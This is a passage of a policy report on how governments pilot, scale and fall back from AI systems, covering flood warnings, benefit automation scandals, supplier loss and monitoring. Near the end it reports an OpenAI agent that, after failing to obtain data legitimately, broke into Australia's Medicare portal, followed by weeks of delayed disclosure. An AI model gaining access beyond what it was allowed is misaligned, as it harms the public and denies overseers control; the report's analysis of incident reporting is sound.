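The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, reports in *Artificial intelligence* that weather services already use AI in daily forecasting. Many AI tools for nowcasting (forecasting the next few minutes or hours) and for forecasting weeks or months ahead are still on trial. The table adds examples from a webinar programme (WMO, 2026), European conference abstracts (EMS, 2026) and the case studies in ITU's *Leveraging AI to Enhance Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems*,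 a UN report.

| Step | What the tools do | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Simulate radar images from satellite pictures where there is little radar | In use: Hong Kong has published nowcasts made this way for southeast Asia since December 2025 |
| Forecast | Predict weather days ahead, rain in the next few hours, and river floods | Days ahead: in use in Europe and North America. Rain: in use in South Korea and Hong Kong, in testing in West Africa. Floods: WMO and Google have run a pilot study with four national services |
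| Decision to warn | Propose warnings from the latest forecasts | In use in Switzerland, prototypes in Germany; not all of this software is AI |
| Message | Draft bulletins and disaster reports | China's MAZU system writes reports; elsewhere mostly in development |
| Delivery | Find people whom phone alerts cannot reach | Tried in Liberia |
| Response | Release aid when a forecast passes a set limit | Pilots, including one in Nigeria in 2024 |

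The Swiss tool sends forecasters a proposed rain warning each morning, with its level, area, times and expected rainfall. They accept, change or reject the proposal, and add advice to the public before issuing a warning. Counting how often forecasters change or reject proposals would help show whether they are checking them.

A flood warning helps only if the service predicts the flood, the warning reaches people, and they act on it. Suppose a service predicts 80 percent of floods, its warnings reach half the households at risk, and half of those households act. If these chances are independent, an average of 20 percent of at-risk households (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5) will protect themselves from a flood. A new model that predicts 90 percent of floods would raise this to 22.5 percent, while keeping the old model and reaching 80 percent of households would raise it to 32 percent.

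### When a forecast justifies action

Somebody has to decide how likely a flood must be before it is worth acting. Suppose protection costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L* if the flood comes. Anyone who protects pays *C* either way, while anyone who doesn't will lose *p* × *L* on average, where *p* is the probability of a flood. Protection is therefore the cheaper choice when

*p* > *C* / *L*

Forecasters call this the cost-loss rule. If flood barriers cost a shopkeeper 20,000 and would save 200,000 of stock, the shopkeeper should put them up whenever the chance of a flood is above 10 percent. A clinic that could save equipment worth 1 million for the same cost should put them up whenever the chance is above 2 percent.

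Suppose there are floods on 10 days out of 100, and a town can choose between two warning systems:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Floods caught | 8 | 9 |
| Floods missed | 2 | 1 |
| False alarms | 12 | 25 |
| Cost of protection, at 20,000 per warning | 400,000 | 680,000 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 200,000 (shop) | 800,000 | 880,000 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 1 million (clinic) | 2.4 million | 1.68 million |

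The shopkeeper should choose A and the clinic B. System B catches one more flood than A but issues 14 more warnings, at a total cost of 280,000, so it is worth having only for people who would lose more than 280,000 in a flood. A town therefore can't find one system that suits both by asking which is more accurate.

The clinic would do better to put up its barriers every day, for 2 million, than to rely on A, because it floods on 2 of the 80 days when A gives no warning. That is 2.5 percent, above the clinic's limit of 2 percent. When B gives no warning, the chance of a flood is 1 in 66, or about 1.5 percent, so the clinic can leave the barriers down.

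A service that publishes probabilities lets the shop and the clinic each apply their own limit, provided the probabilities are right. If a model gives a 12 percent chance of flooding when the true chance is 6 percent, the shopkeeper will put up barriers that aren't worth the money. The rule is harder to apply when lives are at stake, because many people refuse to put a price on them. But an official who orders an evacuation at a 5 percent chance is still judging that the loss it would prevent is at least 20 times the cost.

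### Cash before a flood

Aid agencies apply a similar rule when they send money based on a forecast. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes how the World Food Programme used two triggers in Bangladesh in 2020. When forecasts gave a more than 50 percent chance that the Jamuna River would exceed a one-in-five-year flow, staff began phoning households to check their details. They sent money only after the second trigger a week later, which was based on the water level expected in five days. Phone calls cost little, so it made sense to start them on weaker evidence.

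The programme sent 23,434 households enough money for about two weeks of food, mostly before the river peaked. The researchers compared them with households on the same lists that got nothing because they had no active account with the one payment company the programme used. Three months later, children in the paid households were 5 percent more likely to have eaten three meals the day before, and adults reported 18.7 percent higher life satisfaction. The paid households had also been more likely to evacuate people and livestock. The two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. The study also cannot show whether sending the money early helped more than sending it later would have, because the comparison group got no money at all.

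A randomised trial has since made that separation. *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) randomised 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh. In the main comparison, every household received a flood warning and the same single payment, $115 in Nepal and $41 in Bangladesh, but some villages were paid within days of the flood peak and others a month or more afterwards. Before the later payments were due, the early group scored 2.4 percent higher on a measure of diet, was 4.2 percentage points more likely to be eating acceptably, and had symptoms of depression that were 0.1 standard deviations lower. These differences disappeared once both groups had the cash, so early payment brought modest relief sooner without leaving families worse off later.

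Neither study tested AI. The payments depended on conventional river forecasts, including those from the European Union's Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS). The trial also did not measure the harm a wrong forecast can do, because the programme had chosen the recipients in both groups before the flood.

News reports can blur this distinction. In a randomised trial in six communities in northeast Nigeria, the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, compared giving people cash before floods with giving it afterwards (IRC, 2023). The Star's *Armed with AI and cash, Nigerian farmers act before floods* (2024) reports that more than half of the farmers who received cash said they had used it to harvest early, raise their storage barns and stock up on food. The newspaper calls GloFAS an AI model, but the charity GiveDirectly describes it as a hydrological system.

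GiveDirectly did use AI in Kogi state, Nigeria, in 2024, when it paid people $105 each if Google's flood model indicated that a fifth of their community's land would flood. GiveDirectly's *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (2025) gives dates showing that 3,250 people were paid before the flood peaked and another 1,400 were paid three days after the peak because of identity checks, although its summary says over 4,600 got the money before the peak. All 53 communities the charity had chosen flooded, which is encouraging, but this doesn't show how many other places flooded without a payment. Local people watching the river also spotted some early floods that the charity thinks the AI alone might have missed.

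The charity reports that recipients' weekly incomes more than doubled and that the share of recipients short of food fell from 97 to 7 percent. But the charity had no comparison group, and recipients also received a second payment of $210. Some of the improvement might have happened anyway as the water went down.

### Flood alerts in Bihar

Google also sends flood alerts to Android phones. In the Indian state of Bihar, researchers are testing whether trained volunteers help those alerts reach more people. J-PAL's *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India* describes the trial, which covers 319 village councils in areas that get the phone alerts. Some of the councils, chosen by lottery, also get volunteers to pass the warnings on.

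A survey of 634 households after the 2022 flood season found that those in places with volunteers received 2.37 more alerts on average than those without, an increase of 290 percent. They were also 46.5 percent more likely to receive a warning before the water arrived. Households further from the river were 42.8 percent more likely to take protective action than similar households without volunteers, according to J-PAL's *Flood Early Warning Systems for Rural Populations in South Asia*. The researchers have not yet reported whether fewer people fell ill or lost income.

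Both groups had the same AI forecasts, so the whole difference between them comes from how warnings were delivered. A state with limited money could reasonably fund volunteers before a better model.

### India's monsoon forecasts

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent text messages to about 38 million farmers with AI-based forecasts of when the monsoon rains would begin in their area. A farmer who plants after a brief early shower may lose the crop if dry weather follows, while one who waits too long loses part of the season.

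*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) explains how the team behind the forecasts chose the models. The team defined the start of the rains by what matters for planting, and compared six AI models and one physics-based model with a simple rule, the historical average date for each area. Up to 15 days ahead, most models' errors in India's main monsoon region were about two days smaller than the rule's. From 16 to 30 days ahead, most models did no better than the rule. No model was best on every measure or in every region, so the ministry's forecasts combined two of them.

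The monsoon starts once a year, so the researchers had only six seasons, 2019 to 2024, that most of the models had not been trained on. They also tested the models on 1965 to 1978, before the training data began, because India's rain gauge records go back that far and AI models take little computing power to run. The starting conditions for those years are less accurate, but other agencies could still use old records this way to test an AI model on rare events.

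The 2025 season was a hard test because the rains reached southern India very early, and then most of central India stayed dry for almost three weeks. Both chosen models had predicted this pattern on 20 May. But the forecasts were generally overconfident before the team corrected them. False confidence would most hurt farmers with no savings, who can't afford to plant twice.

None of this shows what the 38 million farmers did with the messages. The best evidence comes from an earlier trial in 250 villages in Telangana. *The value of forecasts*, by Burlig, Jina and colleagues, found that farmers who received a monsoon forecast changed their expectations and the area they planted. *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation*, an earlier account of the trial, reports that farmers who received a worse forecast than they expected planted substantially less land and cut some of their spending.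 The trial's forecast came from a Potsdam research institute, not from the AI models India used in 2025.

*How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports a World Bank claim that AI-powered forecasts saved small farmers in the state up to $560. Because that figure describes the farmers who gained most, a ministry should not use it as an average when budgeting.

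India's weather service launched its own system in May 2026. It issues forecasts every Wednesday for 3,196 local areas, up to four weeks ahead (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). The forecasts for the third and fourth weeks need the most checking, given how the individual models performed in the earlier tests.

The trials give good evidence that people use early warnings and early cash, and separate tests show that AI can supply some of the forecasts. No trial described here compared outcomes for people who received warnings from an AI model with outcomes for people who received them from a conventional one. Withholding the better warning would be hard to justify, but a government could run both models for a season, warn everyone when either predicts a flood, and record which would have given people more time.

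### False alarms and trust

The cost-loss example assumed that people respond to every warning. If the clinic's staff act on all of A's warnings but ignore more than about 9 percent of B's because they are tired of its false alarms, A becomes cheaper than B.

Evidence that false alarms do this kind of damage comes mostly from the United States. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that expected tornado deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher in areas where the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher. The study was observational, so something else about those areas may explain part of the difference. In an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), people decided whether to salt icy roads using advice that was sometimes wrong. Slightly lowering the false alarm rate did not significantly change how often they followed the advice, but adding the probability of frost did, and it also improved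 their decisions. Both studies predate current AI models, and people may be more or less forgiving of a machine's errors than of a human forecaster's.

People also can't judge a forecast's accuracy if they receive it late. In Bihar, households with volunteers were 57 percent more likely to report receiving highly accurate alerts, even though the forecasts were the same. Part of the difference is because more alerts reached them, but the result suggests that poor delivery can make a good model look unreliable.

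AI and other automated tools can add to the problem because they update often. Germany's thunderstorm model produces new results every five minutes, and its warning level may jump up and down before a storm. Researchers at the German weather service explain in EMS that they are therefore testing software that smooths the levels over several updates. The service is also working out when to send phone notifications so that people don't tire of them. In its pilot, a government should count changed and withdrawn warnings as well as false alarms.

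### People whom warnings miss

AI could help most in countries that can't afford a large physics-based system. Masiwal and colleagues note that a one-day forecast in a poor country can be less accurate than a seven-day forecast in a rich one. But WMO warns that AI models may do worse where there are few observations to learn from. Data can also arrive too late to be useful. The West African nowcasting project trained its model on satellite rainfall estimates that arrive about four hours late, so it had to switch to a faster source for live tests of forecasts for the next few hours.

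Missed warnings are also hardest to detect in places with few gauges. If a village without a river gauge floods without warning, the official record may show neither the flood nor the missed warning, so the village appears well served. Satellite images and household surveys can fill some of the gaps in the record. The agency should also publish missed warnings by region, since a good national average may come mostly from the places with the best instruments.

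Phones don't reach some of the people at greatest risk. In a 2019 survey of 81 flood-affected villages in Bihar, only about one person in five used a smartphone. In rural Kogi, about 15 percent of people had no access to any mobile phone in 2016, and they were probably among the poorest. GiveDirectly enrolled people by text code and phone call, but it also sent staff to look for 3,000 people who had not answered. Some had left their phones charging elsewhere, and others had to climb a tree to get a signal.

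Liberia tried to find such gaps before a disaster. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, and its partners combined an AI-generated population map, detailed to 100 metres, with maps of mobile coverage and flood-prone land. The government needs sirens, radio or volunteers to warn people who live in flood-prone areas without a mobile signal. This is a modest use of AI, and mistakes are easy to find by visiting the villages.

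Language also limits how many people a warning reaches. When Google extended its flood alerts to all of India, they supported nine local languages and used pictures to show how far the water would rise, according to VentureBeat's *Google expands AI-powered flood alerts to all of India*. India's constitution lists 22 languages, and people speak many more.

### Alerts that AI writes or translates

Language models could fill some of those gaps cheaply. The ITU lists a proposal to automatically turn Bangladesh's warnings into simpler text, indigenous languages, voice messages and sign language. In *Forecasting the Future*, Jean, Pappenberger and colleagues (2025) describe a more ambitious system in which one AI model reads radar images, another drafts the bulletin and a third looks up the official procedures. They think some routine forecasts may become fully automatic, but that experts will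 probably keep checking warnings that protect lives. They give no error rates for the drafts.

A government should measure those errors itself, in each language, and grade them by how they could change what a reader does. A clumsy phrase matters little, but a wrong river name, a wrong hour, or "stay" where the original had "leave" could kill people, and everyone who speaks that language would get the same mistake at once. Even if native speakers find no such error in 300 translated alerts, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Minority languages are likely to have the highest error rates, because models are trained on less text in those languages and the agency has fewer staff who can spot a mistake.

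For urgent warnings, it is safer to have people translate a small set of standard sentences in advance and let software fill in the place, time and water level. The agency can then use the language model only for longer background texts, which staff have time to read. Review gets harder as output grows. China's weather agency reports that its international warning platform cut the time to produce a global hazard bulletin from about 3.5 hours to one hour, and that the number of warning products rose by 136 percent. If AI wrote that much more text, the same number of reviewers would have less than half as much time for each item.

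### Who may issue a warning

In the United States, the National Hurricane Center issues hurricane warnings, but state and local officials order evacuations. Other countries divide these powers differently under their own laws. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) holds that national weather services must remain the authoritative source of public warnings. Its secretary-general, Celeste Saulo, argues in WMO's *AI in Disaster Resilience* (2026) that people trust official warnings because public institutions know the local risks and answer to the communities they serve.

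This principle is not a law, and WMO has an interest in it because national weather services are its members. There is still a good case for it, since two conflicting alerts may lead people to wait for a third or to believe whichever is more convenient. But a service that ignores a private model could miss a flood that the model predicted. During Hurricane Isaias, a company's AI model was right while conventional models pointed to a different state.

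Many disagreements between forecasts will not affect the decision. Suppose the national service puts the chance of a flood at 5 percent and a company's model puts it at 30 percent. The clinic, with a limit of 2 percent, should act on either figure, and an evacuation worthwhile only above 40 percent should not go ahead on either. The disagreement matters only to people whose limit lies between 5 and 30 percent, such as the shopkeeper.

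For those cases, the government needs an agreement with the company before the flood season. It could, for example, require the company to call the duty forecaster before sending an alert that goes beyond the official one. The forecaster would then have a fixed time to issue a warning or record the reason for not doing so. At the end of the season, both could compare their records with the floods that occurred. US hurricane forecasters avoid much of the problem by using DeepMind's model as one source for a single official forecast.

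Aid agencies should be part of the agreement too. GiveDirectly could pay people based on Google's forecasts without legal authority to issue warnings. But Pople and colleagues suggest that families in Bangladesh may have taken receiving money as a sign that a flood was coming. If the weather service has not yet issued a warning, a payment could be the first one a village gets.

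## Deciding to expand, hold or stop, and keeping a way back

When a pilot ends, the agency can expand the system, hold it at its current size while collecting more evidence, or stop. If nobody decides, the system usually stays, because staff keep using it and the contract renews. The agency can reasonably expand on weaker evidence if it could return to the old process within days. Amsterdam could stop Smart Check easily because caseworkers had been screening applications by hand only months earlier.

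### Reading the pilot's result

The benefits office in the earlier example will accept a system that is at most one percentage point worse than staff. With 10,000 reviewed claims in each group, the measured difference in error rates is uncertain by about 0.6 points either way, so the pilot could end in any of these ways:

| Measured difference | Plausible range | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points worse than staff | 0.4 better to 0.8 worse | Expand, because the whole range is acceptable |
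| 0.7 points worse | 0.1 to 1.3 worse | Hold, because the true difference could be on either side of the limit |
| 1.8 points worse | 1.2 to 2.4 worse | Stop, or go back to testing on closed cases |

The office should expand the system only if its error rate passes, serious errors stay below the office's limit, no group of claimants fares much worse than it would under staff, and the time saved leads to more finished work. If the system is no worse than staff but saves nothing, the office has no reason to buy it.

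A decision to hold should specify what the office needs to find out and when the hold ends. To settle the middle case in the table, the office would have to cut the uncertainty to about 0.3 points, which would take four times as many claims. Reviewing the additional 30,000 claims in each group at 14 minutes apiece would take 14,000 hours. The office might do better to find out what causes the errors, fix it and run a new pilot. If the end date passes without a decision, the office should switch the system off, so that its supporters have to make the case for keeping it.

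The office may also want to expand the system only for the types of claim it handled well. That is sensible if the plan named those types in advance. If someone noticed the pattern afterwards, it could be chance, and the office should confirm it on new claims before expanding.

### What changes at scale

Agencies often pilot a system on easy cases, then give it the rest. In the earlier example, staff and the system each made errors on 2 percent of straightforward claims and 9.5 percent of difficult ones. An office that piloted the system only on straightforward claims might expect 40,000 wrong decisions a year across its 2 million claims. If 40 percent of claims are difficult, it will get 100,000.

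Staff may also check the system's work less carefully once it becomes routine. Suppose 6 percent of its recommendations are wrong and staff in the pilot, who know that evaluators are watching, catch half of them. The final error rate is 3 percent. If staff in ordinary branches catch only a quarter, the rate rises to 4.5 percent, which means 30,000 more wrong decisions a year with no change in the software. The office can check for this by adding closed files with known errors to the queue, since no claimant is waiting on them. Airports similarly add images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags and record whether screeners notice.

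Appeals grow with volume too. If claimants appeal 1 percent of decisions, a pilot of 10,000 claims produces 100 appeals, which the existing team can handle. Two million claims produce 20,000 appeals. If the system raises the appeal rate to 1.5 percent, the office gets 10,000 more, and handling those at three hours each would take about 19 full-time staff.

Claimants and their advisers learn what the system flags. A fall in the number of flagged claims might mean less fraud, or it might mean that dishonest claimants have learned which wording avoids a flag. The office can tell the difference only by checking a random sample of unflagged claims. It should compare each new group of branches with the pilot before adding the next group, so that a decline in performance affects five branches instead of all 20.

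### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple arithmetic rather than AI, is a well-documented example of a government expanding an automated process without checking whether its results were right. Benefit payments depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but tax records usually gave a total for a longer period, often a year. From 2015, the scheme divided that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

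Suppose someone was unemployed for half the year, claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income, then earned A$26,000 in the other half. Averaging that income over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing, so they appear to have hidden A$13,000.

Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 such mismatches a year and could ask employers for payslips. At its height, the automated system began about 20,000 cases a week, and it left people to find payslips that were sometimes years old. If they couldn't, a debt could be based on the average.

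The government did not act on legal advice against the scheme. The royal commission that investigated it reported in 2023 that lawyers in the social services department had advised in late 2014 that averaging in this way did not fit the law. The government also did not check the method's accuracy before expanding the scheme. Comparing a few hundred averaged debts with payslips would probably have exposed the fault. The Commonwealth Ombudsman wrote in 2017 that better user testing and a more gradual rollout could have reduced many of the scheme's problems.

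Another warning came from Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, who ruled in several cases from March 2017 that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge his rulings, which were unpublished, and went on averaging other people's incomes until November 2019. When a ruling rejects an agency's method, rather than correcting a mistake in a single file, the agency should pause similar decisions until a lawyer from outside the project has reviewed them.

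In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves while facing such debts. In September 2025, ten years after the scheme began, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past cases to score applications for childcare benefit, and staff reviewed the highest-scoring ones. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the reviewers were not told why an application had scored highly, so they had little basis for questioning the score.

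Automation was only part of the problem. Officials also pursued whole groups of parents through fraud investigations that people, rather than software, had started. They interpreted the law to mean that a parent who had failed to pay a small share of the childcare costs could have to repay the entire benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted that interpretation until October 2019.

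The tax authority could have limited the harm with two checks. It could have compared the model's false alarms for citizens and non-citizens, as Amsterdam later did with Smart Check. It could also have examined what happened to families after the model flagged them, since even modest errors are dangerous when each can lead to financial ruin. Human review did not limit the harm because the reviewers, their managers and the courts all applied the same harsh rule.

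The national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of 232 families in August 2017. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the next month. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and many were still waiting for full compensation. In both countries, stopping the process took far less time than repairing the damage. An agency that automates debts or penalties should therefore keep enough records to find and repay everyone affected by a faulty rule.

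### Losing a supplier overnight

An agency may also have to stop using a system that works well. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted military use of models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic refused to drop safeguards against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump accused it of trying to strong-arm the government and told most agencies to stop using its products immediately, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* shows how differently agencies were placed in the first days:

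| Agency | What it used Claude for | Position after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Coding, by about 100 engineers | Moved to tools from OpenAI and Google, "easily" by its own account |
| State Department | An internal chatbot with thousands of users | Removed Claude from a chatbot that already ran on several models |
| NASA | One pilot chatbot and another in planning | Unclear whether either had an alternative |
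| Office of Personnel Management | An early trial of summaries and drafting | Stopped, and expected no effect on its work |

The health department had given Claude to all its staff only the previous December. FedScoop reports that an internal email promised to preserve users' history. But thousands of employees had only a few hours to save their work, and some lost chats and code, according to The Hill. Staff could still use ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, according to Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting*.

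Some agencies had to work out where they were using Claude. Developers reportedly first built Elsa, the Food and Drug Administration's review assistant, on Claude. The Department of Veterans Affairs had Claude inside another company's security product, which reached the model through Amazon's cloud service. Treasury's public list of AI uses didn't mention Claude. After the order, the health department asked its divisions to map their dependencies and look for alternatives. An agency can do this without time pressure before anything goes wrong.

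The courts did not settle the matter quickly, but an agency with a tested alternative did not have to guess how they would rule. In August a judge in California ruled that the government-wide ban and the Pentagon's label of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" were unlawful retaliation, although the government remained free to choose its suppliers (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026). Four weeks later an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate label issued under a different rule. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to block work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

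Governments outside the United States also risk losing access to a model because of US export controls. On 12 June 2026, a US export control order barred all foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received the order at 5:21 pm and had to disable both models for every customer in order to comply. Its other models stayed available. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions about two and a half weeks later. A ministry that relied on Fable 5 could have carried on if it had kept an older Claude model ready. Otherwise, it would have needed another supplier that evening.

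A model that agencies are expecting may also never be released. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed in September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. Any project that had scheduled its launch around that model would have had to wait or redesign. Agencies should plan around models they have already tested.

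### Contract terms that keep choices open

A contract for the benefits office might include these terms:

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Length | One year, with renewals that the office can decline |
| Updates | Thirty days' notice of a new version, and the right to test it and keep the old one meanwhile |
| Data | The office owns its inputs, outputs, logs and test cases and can export them in a usable format |
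| Components | The supplier names every model and subcontractor in the product and reports changes |
| Leaving | The supplier takes part in a yearly rehearsal of a switch and helps with a real one |
| Incidents | The supplier reports within 72 hours of discovery, even if the incident happened months earlier |

Suppliers usually charge less for a longer commitment. Suppose a system costs 10 million a year on annual terms, or 8 million a year if the office commits to three years. The long contract costs 24 million whether or not the office keeps using the system. On annual terms, the office pays 30 million if it stays for three years and 10 million if it leaves after one. The two options cost the same on average if the chance of leaving after a year is 30 percent. Many offices would put the chance higher, given how quickly models have been changing, so annual terms would cost them less on average.

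A very low price can be misleading for a similar reason. Anthropic offered US agencies a year of Claude for $1 each, but the health department still had to bear the cost of moving thousands of users off it within months.

If the supplier can see the office's test cases, it may train the model on them, on purpose or by accident, and the next version will look better than it is. The office should keep the answers private and add new cases regularly. When it rehearses a switch to another model, it should test the complete product, because instructions written for one model may work badly with another. The rehearsal could start with the stored cases and end with a few teams using the second model for a day.

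The White House budget office's 2025 memo on buying AI, M-25-22, tells US agencies to guard against dependence on one vendor, including through contract terms on moving data and knowledge to a successor. A small town council has far less bargaining power than a federal department and may get these terms only through a joint or national contract.

No contract could have kept Fable 5 running in June, since the supplier had to obey the order. An agency can reduce that risk by keeping a second model from a company in another country, or one it can run on its own computers. The second model can be somewhat less capable, as long as it passes the same tests.

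### What staff forget

An agency that plans to go back to manual work needs people who can still do it. Some of the most direct evidence of skill loss comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared 1,443 procedures done without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it and the three months after. Experienced doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, and the clinics were busier in the later period, so tiredness or a different mix of patients may explain some of the fall.

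Some skills fade faster than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less automation than usual. The pilots still handled the controls well but had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Staff in a benefits office might likewise remember which forms to fill in but lose the ability to judge a contradictory file. A rehearsal that uses only simple claims wouldn't reveal this loss.

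New recruits may never learn to decide claims without AI. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some Turkish secondary school pupils an ordinary chatbot while they practised mathematics. Those pupils solved 48 percent more practice problems than pupils without it, then scored 17 percent lower in an exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss. The results may not apply to caseworkers, but an office could reasonably have new staff decide claims by hand for their first few months.

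### What a fallback costs

The obvious objection is that paying for two processes indefinitely cancels the savings from AI. Suppose staff take 15 minutes to handle a claim without the system and 5 minutes with it. For 2 million claims a year, the system would save about 333,000 of 500,000 staff hours. An office that kept enough staff to decide every claim by hand would lose that saving, though its decisions might still be more accurate.

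A partial fallback takes much less staff time. If staff decide a random 5 percent of claims by hand, the office gives up 5 percent of the saving, or about 17,000 hours. Each officer would work without the system for roughly three days a month, and the office could keep comparing staff with the AI.

If the system failed, those staff could decide only about 37 percent of incoming claims. A month's failure would leave around 105,000 claims waiting, and once the system returned, staff working 10 percent overtime would need about six months to clear them. That delay could be tolerable for routine reviews, but not for people with no money for food. The office should decide beforehand which claims go first, and whether it can extend existing payments automatically until staff catch up. If fewer than 37 percent of claims are urgent, the remaining staff can decide all the urgent ones on time.

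The fallback also needs working tools and someone with the authority to use it. Staff have to be able to open files and issue payments when the AI product is down, so the office should keep the old screens through software upgrades. A named duty manager should be able to switch the system off without asking the project sponsor. The office should then practise working without it, unannounced if possible, and record how many claims staff decide in a day and how many they get wrong.

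A second AI supplier can restore full capacity faster than people can, but both models may misread the same documents, and a court could forbid automated recommendations altogether. Returning to staff decisions would also do harm if those decisions were biased or careless. In that case, the office should improve the old process or fall back to a simple rule it has tested.

The right amount of duplication depends on what happens when the service stops. Agencies can do without a formal fallback for a drafting assistant, because losing it is an inconvenience. A flood-warning centre needs forecasters who can take over within minutes. Many benefits offices fall between the two.

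### Watching the system after expansion

After expansion, reviewers should keep checking a random sample of decisions. Suppose they check 100 a week and the normal error rate is 5 percent. Over four weeks, the office would expect about 20 errors. If it investigates whenever it finds 29 or more, it has about a 3 percent chance of investigating when the error rate hasn't changed. If the rate has risen to 8 percent, it has roughly a three-in-four chance of noticing within those four weeks. By then, about 4,600 more claimants will have received a wrong decision.

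The reviews take about 93 hours over the four weeks, which is little time for an office of this size. Faster signals can help the office decide where to look. For example, staff may suddenly reject more recommendations, or appeals from one branch may succeed more often. If the office has recorded the model version with each recommendation, it can check whether an update caused the change. A week with few rejections is weak evidence of safety, since staff who have stopped checking will also reject few recommendations.

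Staff also need a simple way to report single events that a sample would miss, including errors they caught in time. Governments should require an incident report when the system does something it was not permitted to do, or when several serious errors share a cause, whether or not anyone intended harm.

### The Medicare portal breach

The breach in Australia shows how slowly news of an incident can travel. OpenAI had asked an agent, running internally without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a health statistics institute, the agent broke into a reporting portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, holds data on about 27.5 million people, according to the national audit office, ANAO. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had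 read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file, and that there was no evidence it had reached patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents that the government released to parliament:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
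| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after a review of past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia's public address for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of it | 92 |

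OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* apologises for both the access and the company's response.

In the 28 September post, OpenAI calls the breach "a new kind of cyber incident" and promises to help develop ways for companies and governments to disclose such events.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), finds that OpenAI's disclosure was inadequate in both timing and method. It also finds that the government's procedures worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise an incident like this one. Officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so they did not consider its wider consequences early on. PM&C expects more incidents and recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting with a time limit.

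The government has since said it will require companies to report AI breaches and will create a regulator, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). The government also plans "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

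A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. European data protection law gives organisations 72 hours to report a breach of personal data once they know about it. If the same limit had applied from 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days sooner. The earlier 54-day delay would have remained, because OpenAI had not yet found the incident in its own records. A law would also have to require companies to monitor their agents closely enough to notice a break-in when it happens.

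Contract terms might not have helped either, because the agent was part of OpenAI's internal work, not a service that Services Australia had bought. An agency that uses no AI can suffer the same kind of breach. Its protection depends on ordinary security, and PM&C recommends replacing old technology and connecting fewer systems to the internet where possible.

Agencies also have to handle reports promptly. OpenAI's email went unread for almost 36 hours, and senior officials elsewhere in government learned of the breach about a week after staff found it. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that a 2023 internal audit had already found Services Australia was not finishing its assessments of data breaches within the 30 days the law allows. The agency said it had dealt with the audit's recommendations, but the national auditor had not verified this.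 An agency can test its readiness by sending a realistic warning to its public inbox at night and timing how long it takes to reach someone who can shut down the affected system.

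## Preparing for much more capable systems

Short contracts and a working fallback help an agency cope with losing a system it already uses. A plan that runs to 2030 also has to allow for systems that don't exist yet, and for how they may affect people outside the agency, including those who claim benefits.

### Why one forecast is not enough

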